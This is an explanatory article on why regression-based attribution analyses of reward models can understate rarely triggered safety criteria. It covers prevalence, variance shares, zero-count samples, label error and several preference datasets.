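# Why attribution analyses of reward models can understate rarely triggered safety criteria

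## What an attribution analysis of a reward model measures

A reward model scores responses to prompts. It is usually a language model altered to output a single number instead of text. In reinforcement learning, a chatbot produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more frequent. The chatbot's behavior therefore depends a great deal on what the reward model scores highly, so people who build or audit these systems want to know what that is.

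An attribution analysis estimates statistically how much different qualities of a response contribute to a reward model's scores or choices. The analyst picks the qualities, called criteria (such as helpfulness, clarity or safety), and obtains a separate score for each. The result is usually a ranking of the criteria. Safety can rank near the bottom for several reasons, only one of which is that it makes no difference to the reward.

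### From pairs of responses to a score

The raw material is a large set of comparisons. A person sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Nobody writes down a score, so the training procedure has to work backwards from choices to scores, and for that it needs an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, then

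P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%. For each pair, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gives to the human's choice, and training adjusts the network to reduce this loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. This description is useful because the analyst will later run much the same kind of regression with criteria in place of the text.

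Only the gap between the two rewards enters the formula. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Since the two responses in a pair share a prompt, the constant could also differ from prompt to prompt. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) makes the related point that the scores have no clear meaning outside a comparison. So if an analyst pools responses to many prompts, some of the spread in the rewards may reflect only which prompt each response answered. Subtracting each prompt's average reward or working with pairs removes that part.

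### Where the criterion scores come from

Human raters are an obvious but expensive source of attribute ratings. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. The participants also rated seven attributes, including factuality, helpfulness and safety, on a scale from 1 to 100, but only for the response they had liked best at the start of each conversation. A response that lost because it was offensive therefore has no human safety rating in the dataset. Among the preferred responses, safety had the highest average rating of the seven attributes, at 85.1.

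A language model acting as a judge is a cheaper source of scores. It reads the response together with a scoring guide and returns a number. The harm guide in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) runs from 1 to 5. A 1 is for a response that declines a harmful instruction or redirects the user to something safe, a 2 is for general information that nobody could act on, and a 5 is for the most harmful responses. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) uses a scale from 0, for no harm, to 3, which covers large-scale casualties. One point means something different on each scale, and on both the analyst still has to decide which score is the lowest that counts as a violation.

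Some reward models produce the criterion scores themselves, through separate output heads. In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had two language models score 20,000 responses from 1 to 5 on accuracy, compliance, clarity, coverage and fidelity. They averaged the two sets of scores and trained five small linear heads to predict the averages from a reward model's internal state. The final reward is the mean of the five outputs, so each head has a known weight of one fifth. Safety is not one of the five criteria, so ranking these heads cannot directly measure its influence. Other models of this type, as Jiang and colleagues explain, combine their heads with a weighted sum or a second learned model. Having separate heads does not explain why a particular head gave the score it did.

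### The usual analysis

With rewards and criterion scores side by side, the analyst fits a regression:

reward = b₀ + b₁ × helpfulness + b₂ × safety + … + error

Each b is a regression coefficient, the change in the predicted reward when that criterion rises by one unit and the other criteria stay fixed. The fitting procedure chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors. When the outcome is a choice between two responses, the analyst instead uses logistic regression on the differences between the responses on each criterion. The analyst then ranks the criteria by the size of their coefficients or by some measure of how much each one improves the prediction.

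Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, ran this analysis on a large scale, using language-model judges instead of a trained reward model. They collected 21 judges' verdicts on 50,013 pairs of responses, along with each judge's comparison of the two responses on 87 attributes. For each judge, they fitted a logistic regression of verdicts on attributes and measured each attribute's importance by the absolute size of its weight. When they split the data in half, the two halves gave very similar weights for every judge they tested this way, with reliabilities of 0.911 or higher. They caution that the weights describe a judge's behaviour, not its internal computation. The same caution applies to reward models, because a regression can identify criteria that correlate with high rewards even if nothing inside the network corresponds to them.

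"Attribution" also refers to work that looks inside the network. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, splits a reward score into contributions from the network's internal components. The score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's last internal state, and each component adds to that state, so the score divides exactly among the components. The components are parts of the network rather than qualities of a response, so a list of them cannot rank safety against helpfulness. Nadaf also swapped each component's activity between a preferred and a rejected response and measured how far the score moved. The components with the largest contributions were not the ones whose swaps moved the score most. The average rank correlation between contribution and swap effect was −0.256 in one reward model and −0.027 in another. An exact decomposition of a score can therefore be a poor guide to what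 would change it.

### Three meanings of "importance"

Suppose an analyst reports that safety is unimportant to a reward model. This might mean that violating the safety criterion barely changes the reward. It might mean that safety explains little of the spread in rewards in the dataset. Or it might mean that the data are too weak to rule out an effect of zero. People easily confuse these readings, partly because the same regression output contains numbers for all three.

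The per-violation effect is the change in reward when a response violates the criterion and everything else stays the same. If the safety variable is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and the regression is a fair description of the reward model, the raw coefficient estimates this effect directly. The size of a raw coefficient depends on the variable's unit. *Variable importance in regression models* (Grömping, 2015) gives the example of a person's height, where switching from centimetres to metres multiplies the coefficient by a hundred although the underlying relationship is the same. Likewise, a safety score from 1 to 100 tends to have a smaller coefficient than one from 1 to 5. With the 0/1 variable, the unit is one violation, which is at least easy to interpret.

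The variance share is a different sort of quantity. Variance is the average squared distance of a set of numbers from their mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. R-squared is the proportion of the variance in the outcome that a regression explains. When the criteria are uncorrelated with each other, R-squared splits cleanly among them, and each one receives

variance share = (coefficient)² × variance of the criterion / variance of the reward

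A criterion can therefore have a small share because its coefficient is small or because its scores hardly vary in the dataset. In Wang and colleagues' model, all five heads have the same coefficient, but a head whose output ranges from 1 to 5 will normally account for more of the spread than one that stays near 4 for almost every response.

*How Not to Lie with Statistics* (King, 1986) gives an example with three observations, in which X is 2, 4 and 4 and Y is 5, 5 and 6. The slope of Y on X is 0.25. The standardized coefficient, which is the slope after both variables are rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, is 0.50. Adding a fourth observation on the same line, with X at 20 and Y at 9.5, leaves the slope at 0.25 but raises the standardized coefficient to about 0.98, because X now varies more. With a single predictor, R-squared is the square of the standardized coefficient, so the share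 of variance that X explains rises from 25% to 96%. Removing the fourth observation lowers that share back to 25%, although the effect of one unit of X on Y is the same throughout.

Researchers have ranked criteria on standardized scales. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) regresses the rewards of several training environments on a harm score and a set of text features, all measured in standard deviations. In one environment, the harm score is the main predictor of reward. In another, Therapy Talk, it has almost no predictive value on its own, and the text features together also explain little of the reward. Its low predictive value there is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the reward the whole regression explains.

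Attribution percentages can also be shares of different totals. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, uses Shapley values, which average the predictive power a predictor adds over all the orders in which predictors can enter the model. It attributes 47% of the criteria's joint predictive power to a paper's contribution, not 47% of all the variation in reviewers' overall scores. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) reports four summaries for each feature: its average magnitude, its direction, its linear relationship with the outcome, and its size relative to the other features in a pair. These summaries may rank the features differently.

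Strength of evidence depends on how precisely the coefficient is estimated. Analysts usually report it as a p-value, the probability of getting an estimate at least as far from zero as the one observed if the true effect were zero. The p-value depends on the number of responses as well as the size of the effect, so a tiny effect can have a low p-value and a large effect can have a high one.

The political scientist Christopher Achen drew much of this distinction in *Interpreting and using regression* (1982). Grömping summarises his three kinds of importance, which do not include strength of evidence. Theoretical importance is the raw coefficient, provided the variable has a natural scale. Level importance is the coefficient times the variable's mean, or how far the variable shifts the average outcome. Dispersion importance concerns the spread of the outcome, and Achen measured it with the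 standardized coefficient. For a variable that is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, theoretical importance is the reward lost to one violation. The variable's mean is the prevalence of violations, so level importance is the average reward lost to violations across the whole dataset.

Achen thought dispersion importance was seldom what anyone wanted to know, and criticised how routinely people reported it. Coleman (2022), in *The Importance of Variable Importance*, considers dispersion the more useful notion in linear regression, but concedes that variable importance has no good general definition. For a safety criterion, Achen's view seems stronger. The spread in a dataset depends on which responses someone happened to collect, and a chatbot in training may produce violations at a quite different rate, so it is more useful to know how much a violation lowers the reward.

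### A reward function with a known answer

It helps to have a case in which the truth is not in dispute. Let the reward be

reward = H − 5V + noise

Here H is helpfulness, with a standard deviation of 1. V is 1 if the response contains a violation and 0 otherwise. The noise stands for everything else that moves the reward, and it also has a standard deviation of 1. H, V and the noise are independent of one another. Real criteria are seldom independent, since a refusal, for instance, is often both safe and unhelpful. But Grömping notes that relative importance has a simple and unique answer when predictors are uncorrelated, so the result of this example doesn't depend on the choice of method.

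The per-violation effect is −5 by definition, so a violation lowers the reward as much as a drop of five standard deviations in helpfulness. If the reward is on the Bradley-Terry scale, a safe response is preferred to an otherwise identical unsafe one 99.3% of the time. The function does not determine how often V equals 1. The variance share depends on that frequency, and the strength of the evidence depends on both that frequency and the number of responses the analyst has.

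If an attribution analysis puts safety near the bottom, there are four explanations to consider:

1. The reward model ignores safety. A violation changes the reward little or not at all, and the small coefficient is correct.
2. Violations hardly occur in the data. The reward model may penalise them heavily, but almost every response has the same safety status, so safety can explain little of the spread.
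3. The safety score is a bad measure of safety. Perhaps the judge misses real violations or marks harmless answers as unsafe, and the regression then describes the reward model's reaction to the wrong thing.
4. The analyst read a p-value as a measure of importance, and took weak evidence of an effect for evidence of a weak effect.

Several of these causes can apply to the same analysis. The coefficient of −5 in the worked function rules out the first. If an analysis of responses scored by that function ranks V last, the cause must be the data, the safety score or how someone read the statistics.

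## Checking whether the data contain enough violations to show an effect

In the worked function, a violation always lowers the reward by 5 points. The share of the spread in rewards that this penalty explains depends on how often violations occur. For a yes-or-no criterion, this relationship is simple enough to derive in full.

### How prevalence sets the variance share

Let p be the prevalence of violations, here the share of responses in which V equals 1. The mean of V is then also p. A violating response lies 1 − p away from that mean and a safe response lies p away. Averaging the squared distances gives

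variance of V = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Multiplying a variable by a constant multiplies its variance by the square of the constant. The safety term in the reward is −5V, which therefore contributes

(effect)² × p(1 − p) = 25p(1 − p)

Helpfulness and the noise each contribute 1 to the variance. The three terms are independent, so their variances add to 2 + 25p(1 − p).

| Violation rate | Variance from safety | Total variance | Safety's share | Helpfulness's share |
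|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.25 | 4.25 | 52.9% | 23.5% |
| 1% | 0.2475 | 2.2475 | 11.0% | 44.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.0250 | 2.0250 | 1.2% | 49.4% |

The reward model is the same in every row, but an analyst would find that safety explains more than twice as much as helpfulness in the first dataset and one-fortieth as much in the last.

The two criteria tie when 25p(1 − p) = 1, at a violation rate of about 4.2%. Below that rate, helpfulness ranks first. At a rate of 0.1%, the penalty for a violation would have to be about 32 points, more than six times the actual penalty, for the two to tie.

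The formula also gives the same value for p and 1 − p, so safety explains as little when 99% of the responses are violations as when 1% are. If the target population is more mixed, both are cases of restricted range, and statisticians have formulas that adjust for this.

An effect can account for a small share of the variance and still be easy to detect. At a violation rate of 0.1%, about ten of 10,000 responses contain a violation. The standard error of the safety coefficient (roughly, how far the estimate moves from one sample to the next) is about 1/√(n × p(1 − p)), or 0.32. So the regression would usually put the coefficient between −5.6 and −4.4 and still attribute only 1.2% of the variance to safety. The number of violations limits the precision, so adding more safe responses barely helps.

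Rates this low are realistic. According to Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of test requests that violated its usage policy. The remaining 1.24% is well below 4.2%, so even in a dataset made up entirely of such requests, safety would account for about 13% of the variance in the worked function, less than helpfulness.

Ordinary traffic contains far fewer opportunities for a violation. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.01% suggest psychosis or mania. Bad answers to these messages must be rarer than the messages themselves. If ChatGPT mishandled one in ten of the suicidal messages, a million responses would contain 50 violations. OpenAI cautions that at these rates, small differences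 in measurement can greatly change the estimates. It also tests its models on conversations selected to provoke failures.

### Pairs in which the two responses differ

Much preference data comes in pairs, and a pair provides information about a yes-or-no safety criterion only if exactly one of its responses is a violation. If each response violates independently with probability p, the probability of such a pair is 2p(1 − p). Out of 10,000 pairs, about 1,800 contain exactly one violation at a violation rate of 10%, 198 at 1% and 20 at 0.1%. Using pairs does not change the shares in the worked function, because taking differences doubles the variance of helpfulness, safety and noise alike.

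The two responses in a real pair are seldom independent, since a prompt that draws a harmful answer from one chatbot is likely to draw one from another. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, had a language model label each response as safe or unsafe in two public datasets. In 49,388 pairs from HH-RLHF, a collection of human choices between chatbot answers, 6.6% of the preferred responses and 12.8% of the rejected ones were unsafe. At the overall rate of 9.7%, the formula predicts that 17.5% of pairs should contain one safe and one unsafe response, but the counts imply that only about 9.8% do. An analyst who estimated the number of useful pairs from the violation rate would therefore expect nearly twice as many as there are.

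The other dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, has the opposite problem of too many violations. Kumar and colleagues found that 82.2% of its preferred responses and nearly all of its rejected ones were unsafe, so only about 16% of its pairs differ on a yes-or-no safety variable. The preferred response is the safer of the two, but when both are unsafe, a yes-or-no variable discards the difference in severity. A graded harm score would keep some of that difference.

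Developers can avoid a shortage of violations by constructing the response pairs themselves. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA paired a safe response with an unsafe one for each harmful prompt.

### When the sample contains no violations

The chance that n independent responses contain no violations is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the violation rate p is 0.1%, there is a 37% chance that a sample of 1,000 responses contains none. V is then 0 for every response, so the regression cannot estimate its coefficient. Software typically drops such a variable, and if someone enters a zero for it in the results table, the missing estimate looks like a measured effect of zero.

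*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a study of how language models behave when tools rarely fail, had this problem in its own data. At the three lowest failure rates, from 0.1% down to 0.01%, the experiment had 90 cells of up to 50 trials each, and none contained a failure. Chance alone predicts about 88 empty cells. On a pooled curve, the lack of failures looked the same as a real effect shrinking to zero, and distinguishing the two required the event counts for each cell.

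A sample without violations does limit how common they can be. To find the limit, look for the rate at which an empty sample would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

When a sample contains no violations, the rule of three puts the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the violation rate at 3 divided by the sample size. If 1,000 responses contain no violation, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%. The rule works for samples larger than about 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who report operations without complications, and credited the formula to Hanley.

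The rule limits only the prevalence, not the effect per violation, and 3/n is a poor estimate of the actual rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002), a statistics paper, warns that using such upper bounds to be conservative can backfire in later predictions or decisions. Putting 0.3% into the variance formula for the worked function gives safety a 3.6% share, which is an upper limit if the effect really is −5.

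Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same mathematics to safety tests such as AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts. If the true rate of harmful responses is 0.1%, a test of this size has a 59% chance of finding none, and reducing that chance below 5% takes 2,995 prompts. Finding none also does little to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, since that result is 0.77 times as likely at the first rate as at the second. If the rate is 1%, however, 299 prompts are enough to reduce the chance of finding none below 5%. A test that finds no violations can therefore be good evidence against common violations while being very poor evidence against rare ones.

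### What seven preference datasets can measure

Counting violations requires knowing in advance what to count. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, ICLR 2026) introduces a method for automatically finding the differences between responses. The paper distinguishes measurable preferences, which are features that vary between the two responses in a pair, from expressed preferences, which are features that predict which response people chose. If the two responses in every pair were equally religious, the data could not show whether people prefer religious or secular responses, however strongly they felt.

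The method converts each response in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to rebuild this difference from a dictionary of 32 features, about 4 of which are active in an average pair. The sign of a feature shows which response has more of it. A language model looks at pairs in which a feature is strongly active and writes a short description of the feature, and a second model checks the description against 300 other pairs. Movva and colleagues keep only the descriptions that pass.

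None of these steps uses the human choices, which enter only in the final logistic regression of the choice on each feature, controlling for the difference in length. The coefficients are standardized, so they depend on how much a feature varies. But Movva and colleagues also report the average change in the predicted win rate when a response has the feature. They calculate this only from pairs in which the feature is active, so it is closer to a per-violation effect. Their prevalence figure is the share of pairs, not responses, in which the feature is active.

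They applied the method to seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The examples below include safety-related features and others for comparison.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
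| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 | 9% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 | 27% |
| PRISM | Withholds personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| PRISM | Answers only "yes" | −32 | 3% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
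| Reddit | Jokes instead of giving advice | +3 | 11% |
| Tulu 3 | Uses coherent, fluent language | +43 | 10% |

In HH-RLHF, engaging with a violent or illegal request and deflecting each lower the win rate by 14 points, but deflection occurs in 23% of pairs and engagement in 9%. If we code each feature as −1, 0 or 1, its variance is roughly its prevalence, so deflection explains about two and a half times as much variance. A ranking by variance share would then put engagement, a safety feature, well below deflection, a stylistic one, despite their equal effects.

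A criterion with a larger penalty can explain less than one with a smaller penalty if it applies to fewer pairs. In PRISM, the penalty for answering only "yes" is more than twice the penalty for withholding an opinion, but by the same rough calculation it explains less because so few pairs contain such an answer.

Whether a dataset can measure safety depends on how its creators produced the responses. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and often differ in whether the model engages with a question or declines it. Community Alignment's came from a single model, which was asked for four answers reflecting diverse values. None of the 31 features that Movva and colleagues describe for Community Alignment concerns refusing or fulfilling a harmful request. An attribution analysis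 of that dataset would probably find little effect of safety, and this result would reflect the responses rather than the annotators' preferences.

### Strong effects in the wrong direction

On LMArena, where members of the public compare the answers of two chatbots, refusing a request lowers the win rate by 31 points, the largest effect of any feature there. Chatbots can refuse harmless requests too, but in the pairs where the feature was strongest, Movva and colleagues found that one response correctly refused a toxic request and the other often produced unsafe content. People overwhelmingly chose the unsafe response. The preference for sexual content remained after the researchers removed every pair with an explicit refusal, so dislike of refusals does not explain the whole pattern.

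A variance share squares the coefficient and Cao and colleagues' importance measure takes its absolute value, so both lose the sign. A high rank for safety on LMArena could therefore mean that people reward violations. Pooling datasets can also hide the effect of safety, because HH-RLHF annotators penalise engagement with violent or illegal requests while LMArena users penalise refusals. The average effect could be close to zero even though safety matters a good deal in both datasets.

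These results concern human choices, and the regressions do not prove that the features caused them. But Movva and colleagues also tested the effect of training a reward model on such choices, using LMArena data. They evaluated the model on RewardBench 2, which checks whether a reward model gives the best response the highest score. On the safety questions, it was right 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. After they swapped the preferred and rejected labels on the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model, safety accuracy rose to 46.2%. Accuracy on the other parts of the benchmark, including mathematics and instruction following, did not change detectably.

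The two source data releases contained about 100,000 and 140,000 comparisons before filtering, so the relabelled pairs were a small minority. A small share of the examples can apparently have a large influence on what a reward model learns about safety. The corrected model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong, so the experiment is better evidence that the labels influence the model than that correcting them fully fixes it.

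### Can a small dictionary miss rare violations?

In a dictionary of 32 features with 4 active at a time, the average feature is active in one pair in eight. The rarest feature that Movva and colleagues list for any dataset occurs in about 1% of pairs. A violation that occurs in one response in a thousand would appear in about 0.2% of pairs if the responses were independent. The autoencoder is unlikely to learn a feature for it, because training reduces the average error in rebuilding the embedding differences, and such a rare difference hardly affects that average.

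Other work also suggests that sparse autoencoders can miss rare concepts. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) explains that a dictionary with fewer features than there are concepts must leave some concepts out or combine several in one feature. Experiments in *Position* (2025) show that the size of the dictionary relative to how often features occur helps determine which ones the network learns consistently. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialised autoencoders because the standard kind represents rare concepts poorly. Combining concepts is a particular problem for safety because if one feature covers everything from mild rudeness to instructions for violence, its effect will mostly reflect the more common cases.

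Movva and colleagues also tried dictionaries of 128 features instead of 32. A smaller proportion of the features were both distinct and reliably described, and predictions of people's choices did not improve, so they concluded that the additional features were largely redundant. But on Community Alignment the number of distinct features rose from 24 to 72. Overall predictive accuracy is also a poor test of whether the new features matter, because a feature active in very few pairs can hardly change it, even when it decides the outcome in those pairs.

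In HH-RLHF, the 32 features achieve only 30% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance in predicting choices, compared with an average of 67% across the datasets. Some of the remainder could involve safety, although Movva and colleagues suggest that it may reflect information that depends on the prompt. The method seems well suited to finding preferences that nobody thought to look for, such as LMArena users' dislike of refusals. For a known and rare violation, labeling the responses directly is safer.

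### Counts to tabulate first

Before fitting a regression, an analyst should count:

- **Violations among all responses**, broken down by type of violation, source of the prompts and chatbot. Ten violations that all answer the same prompt are much weaker evidence than ten from different prompts.
- **The same violations at each plausible cutoff.** As Kaur points out, a stricter judge that flags borderline responses raises the measured rate without any change in the model. It may also lower the average effect, because the added cases are milder.
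- **Empty cells**, with the number of responses and the 3/n limit beside each zero.
- **Pairs in which neither response, one response or both responses are violations.** The middle number is the effective sample size for a yes-or-no safety criterion.
- **Pairs with one violation in which the reward model scores the safe response higher.** For the worked function, this is 99.4% of them, whether violations occur in 10% of responses or 0.1%.

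## Checking whether the safety score measures safety

All of these counts depend on correct safety labels. The labels come from a judge, a list of keywords or an output head, and each makes mistakes. Mistakes in a predictor usually push its coefficient towards zero, so a reward model that penalises violations heavily can appear to penalise them only slightly.

### How random error shrinks a coefficient

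Suppose the judge gives each response a graded harm score. Let X be the true harm and let the judge's score be X + U, where U is random error unrelated to the true harm, the reward or the other criteria. The slope in a regression is the covariance of the predictor and the outcome, divided by the variance of the predictor. The error adds nothing to the covariance, but it does add to the variance underneath. If the criteria are uncorrelated with each other, the result is

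estimated coefficient = true coefficient × reliability

reliability = variance of X / (variance of X + variance of U)

If the safety score has a reliability of 0.7, a true coefficient of −5 becomes −3.5, and harm's share of the variance also falls by 30%. Collecting more responses doesn't correct this, because the estimate converges to −3.5. Random error in the reward is less of a problem because it makes the estimate less precise without biasing it.

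The damage is greater when criteria overlap. If true harm has a correlation of ρ with helpfulness, and helpfulness is measured perfectly, the multiplier becomes

reliability × (1 − ρ²) / (1 − reliability × ρ²)

With a reliability of 0.7 and a correlation of 0.6, the −5 shrinks to −3.0. The regression also attributes part of the missing effect to helpfulness, which then looks more or less important than it is, depending on the sign of the correlation.

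### False flags on a rare violation

A yes-or-no label can miss a violation or flag a safe response. Sensitivity is the share of violations that the labeller flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of safe responses that it flags. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research*, which deals with the same problem in medical diagnosis codes, gives a formula for the observed rate. In the terms used here, it is

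share flagged = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false-positive rate

Suppose the worked function scores 100,000 responses, of which 100 (0.1%) are true violations. The labeller catches all 100, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the 99,900 safe responses, or 999. Only 9.1% of its 1,099 flags are correct.

The unflagged responses are all safe, while the flagged ones are mostly safe and carry the 5-point penalty in only 9.1% of cases. If the labeller's mistakes have nothing to do with helpfulness or the noise, the regression therefore puts the effect of a violation at about −0.45. In general,

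estimated effect = true effect × (share of flagged responses that are violations − share of unflagged responses that are violations)

This labeller classifies 99% of all responses correctly but still removes 91% of the effect. The table shows how this reduction depends on the violation rate. The last column is for a different labeller, which never flags a safe response but misses half of the violations at random.

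| True violation rate | Correct flags | Estimated effect, 1% false positives | Safety's variance share, 1% false positives | Estimated effect, half of violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.7% | −4.59 | 48.1% | −4.74 |
| 1% | 50.3% | −2.51 | 5.5% | −4.97 |
| 0.1% | 9.1% | −0.45 | 0.1% | −5.00 |

When violations are rare, missing half of them barely changes the estimated effect, although it leaves fewer cases to estimate it from. *Bias due to differential and non-differential disease- and exposure misclassification* reports the same asymmetry in vaccine studies, where false positives for vaccination cause the most bias when few people are vaccinated, and false negatives cause the most bias when most people are vaccinated.

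Comparing pairs of responses does not avoid the problem. With this labeller and a violation rate of 0.1%, the unflagged response wins only about 54% of the pairs in which exactly one response is flagged, so the reward model looks nearly indifferent to safety. With correct labels, the unflagged response would win 99.4% of such pairs.

False flags are also unlikely to be random. Suppose the falsely flagged responses were half a standard deviation more helpful than the unflagged ones, perhaps because the labeller tends to flag detailed answers on sensitive subjects. A regression that left out helpfulness would then estimate that violations have almost no effect on the reward. If the falsely flagged responses were even more helpful, violations would appear to raise the reward.

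An analyst who knows the labeller's error rates can in principle correct the estimated effect. As *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* explains, this requires information beyond the main dataset. For rare violations, that information has to be very precise. If the analyst believes the false-positive rate is 0.9% when it is really 1%, the corrected effect is −2.5 instead of −5. If the analyst believes it is 1.1%, the expected number of false flags is 1,100, one more than the total number of flags, so the implied number of violations is negative. Estimating a 1% rate with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points would take about 9,900 hand-labelled safe responses. Checking the 1,099 flags by hand is less work, and it recovers the −5 because this labeller misses no violations.

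### Caution phrases as a measure of safety

In PRISM, one of the seven preference datasets discussed above, a safety measure seems not to have measured what it was meant to. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people in late 2023 and first asked them how important various qualities were in an AI model's answers. Most of them then held several conversations, some on any subject and others about their values or a controversial topic. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100 on a slider. After the conversation, participants rated their preferred answer on each quality and rated how much that quality had mattered to their choice.

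Chen and colleagues represented safety in their analysis of these scores by counting phrases such as "be careful", "seek professional help" and "it is important to note". They compared answers to the same message and controlled for the model, the answer's position on the screen and eleven other features of the text. A one-standard-deviation increase in caution phrases was associated with a rise of 0.05 points in the score, with a standard error of 0.16 and a 95% confidence interval of about −0.3 to 0.4. A one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with a rise of 5.56 points. The dataset was large enough to show that caution phrases had little association with the score.

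This does not show that safety hardly mattered, because the caution phrases did not capture perceived safety either. Their association with how safe participants thought the chosen answer was is −0.01 on a standardised scale. None of the twelve text features did much better, and the strongest, coherence, reached only 0.04. A count of warnings is also an odd measure of safety, since it gives a high score to dangerous instructions that end with a disclaimer and a low one to an ordinary recipe.

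The choice of phrases could have reversed the conclusion. Chen and colleagues counted refusals and disclaimers such as "as an AI" separately, and an increase of one standard deviation in these was associated with a score 2.14 points lower. An analyst who had used refusals to represent safety would have concluded from the same ratings that people dislike safety.

When asked directly, participants rated the importance of safety at 80.5 out of 100 on average, fourth of the seven attributes that Chen and colleagues studied. They also rated their chosen answers higher for safety than for any other attribute. These ratings don't prove that safety influenced the choices. Kirk and colleagues found a strong correlation between how well an answer did on a quality and how much that quality had mattered to the choice, except in the case of safety. Perhaps the answers on offer were usually about equally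 safe. An automatic moderation tool flagged only 0.06% of the text in PRISM, though Kirk and colleagues warn that it may have missed a lot. So the low weight on caution phrases could reflect a shortage of violations as well as a poor measure of safety.

Chen and colleagues also tried two measures based on participants' perceptions. The first combined all twelve text features, weighting each by how well it predicted the perceived attribute. The second, an aggregate profile, was the average rating that other participants had given the model that wrote the answer, so a model they perceived as safe got a high safety profile whatever phrases it used.

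They then tested whether people who gave an attribute a higher priority also rewarded it more in their scores. The figures below show how many points the reward for an attribute rose for each standard deviation increase in priority, with standard errors in brackets.

| Measure of the attribute | Safety | Mean of seven attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Text feature chosen to match it | 0.32 (0.17) | 0.00 (0.09) |
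| Weighted combination of text features | 0.63 (0.20) | 0.33 (0.14) |
| Aggregate profile from other participants | 0.88 (0.27) | 0.85 (0.23) |

When safety is measured by caution phrases, it is unclear whether people who prioritised safety rewarded it more. The estimate from the aggregate profile is nearly three times as large and clearly different from zero. Across the seven attributes, the difference between profiles and matching text features remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

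When Chen and colleagues built the profiles from two separate halves of the participants, the two versions of the safety profile correlated at only 0.35, the lowest of the seven attributes. By the reliability formula, random error of that size would shrink a coefficient to about a third of its true value, although the formula is only a rough guide for a statistical model this complicated. The profiles also describe whole models instead of single answers, and they come only from answers that someone had chosen. Models that did well on one attribute tended to do well on the others, but general quality doesn't seem to explain the whole result. When Chen and colleagues matched each priority with the profile of a different attribute, the average effect was −0.06, compared with 0.93 for the correct matches in the same kind of statistical model.

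This study concerns human ratings, and a reward model could respond to caution phrases quite differently. But anyone who used the same phrases to analyse a reward model would find a coefficient near zero just as hard to interpret.

### Does a head labelled "safety" measure safety?

Some reward models produce their own safety score, but this may not remove the need for an outside measure. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced a well-known example, ArmoRM. It has 19 output heads, and only one, beavertails-is-safe, concerns safety. That head learned from about 30,000 responses in the BeaverTails dataset, each labelled safe or unsafe.

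The other heads were trained on different datasets, for qualities such as helpfulness, honesty and code readability. Most responses had labels for only a few of the 19 qualities, and the training procedure skipped the missing ones. The safety head therefore had no safety labels to learn from for responses in the coding or general helpfulness datasets. Its scores on such responses are extrapolations and could vary for reasons that have little to do with harm.

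All 19 heads take the same internal state as input, and Wang and colleagues found that most of their scores were highly correlated with verbosity. They therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each head's score, choosing the multiple that made the correlation zero in a reference dataset, though it may not be zero in other data. A separate network then weights the adjusted scores according to the prompt. It is meant to give safety a large weight when a prompt could easily draw an unsafe answer and a very small weight when the prompt is a request for help with mathematics. An analyst who regresses the final reward on the raw safety head across all kinds of prompts is using an unadjusted score and averaging over very different weights.

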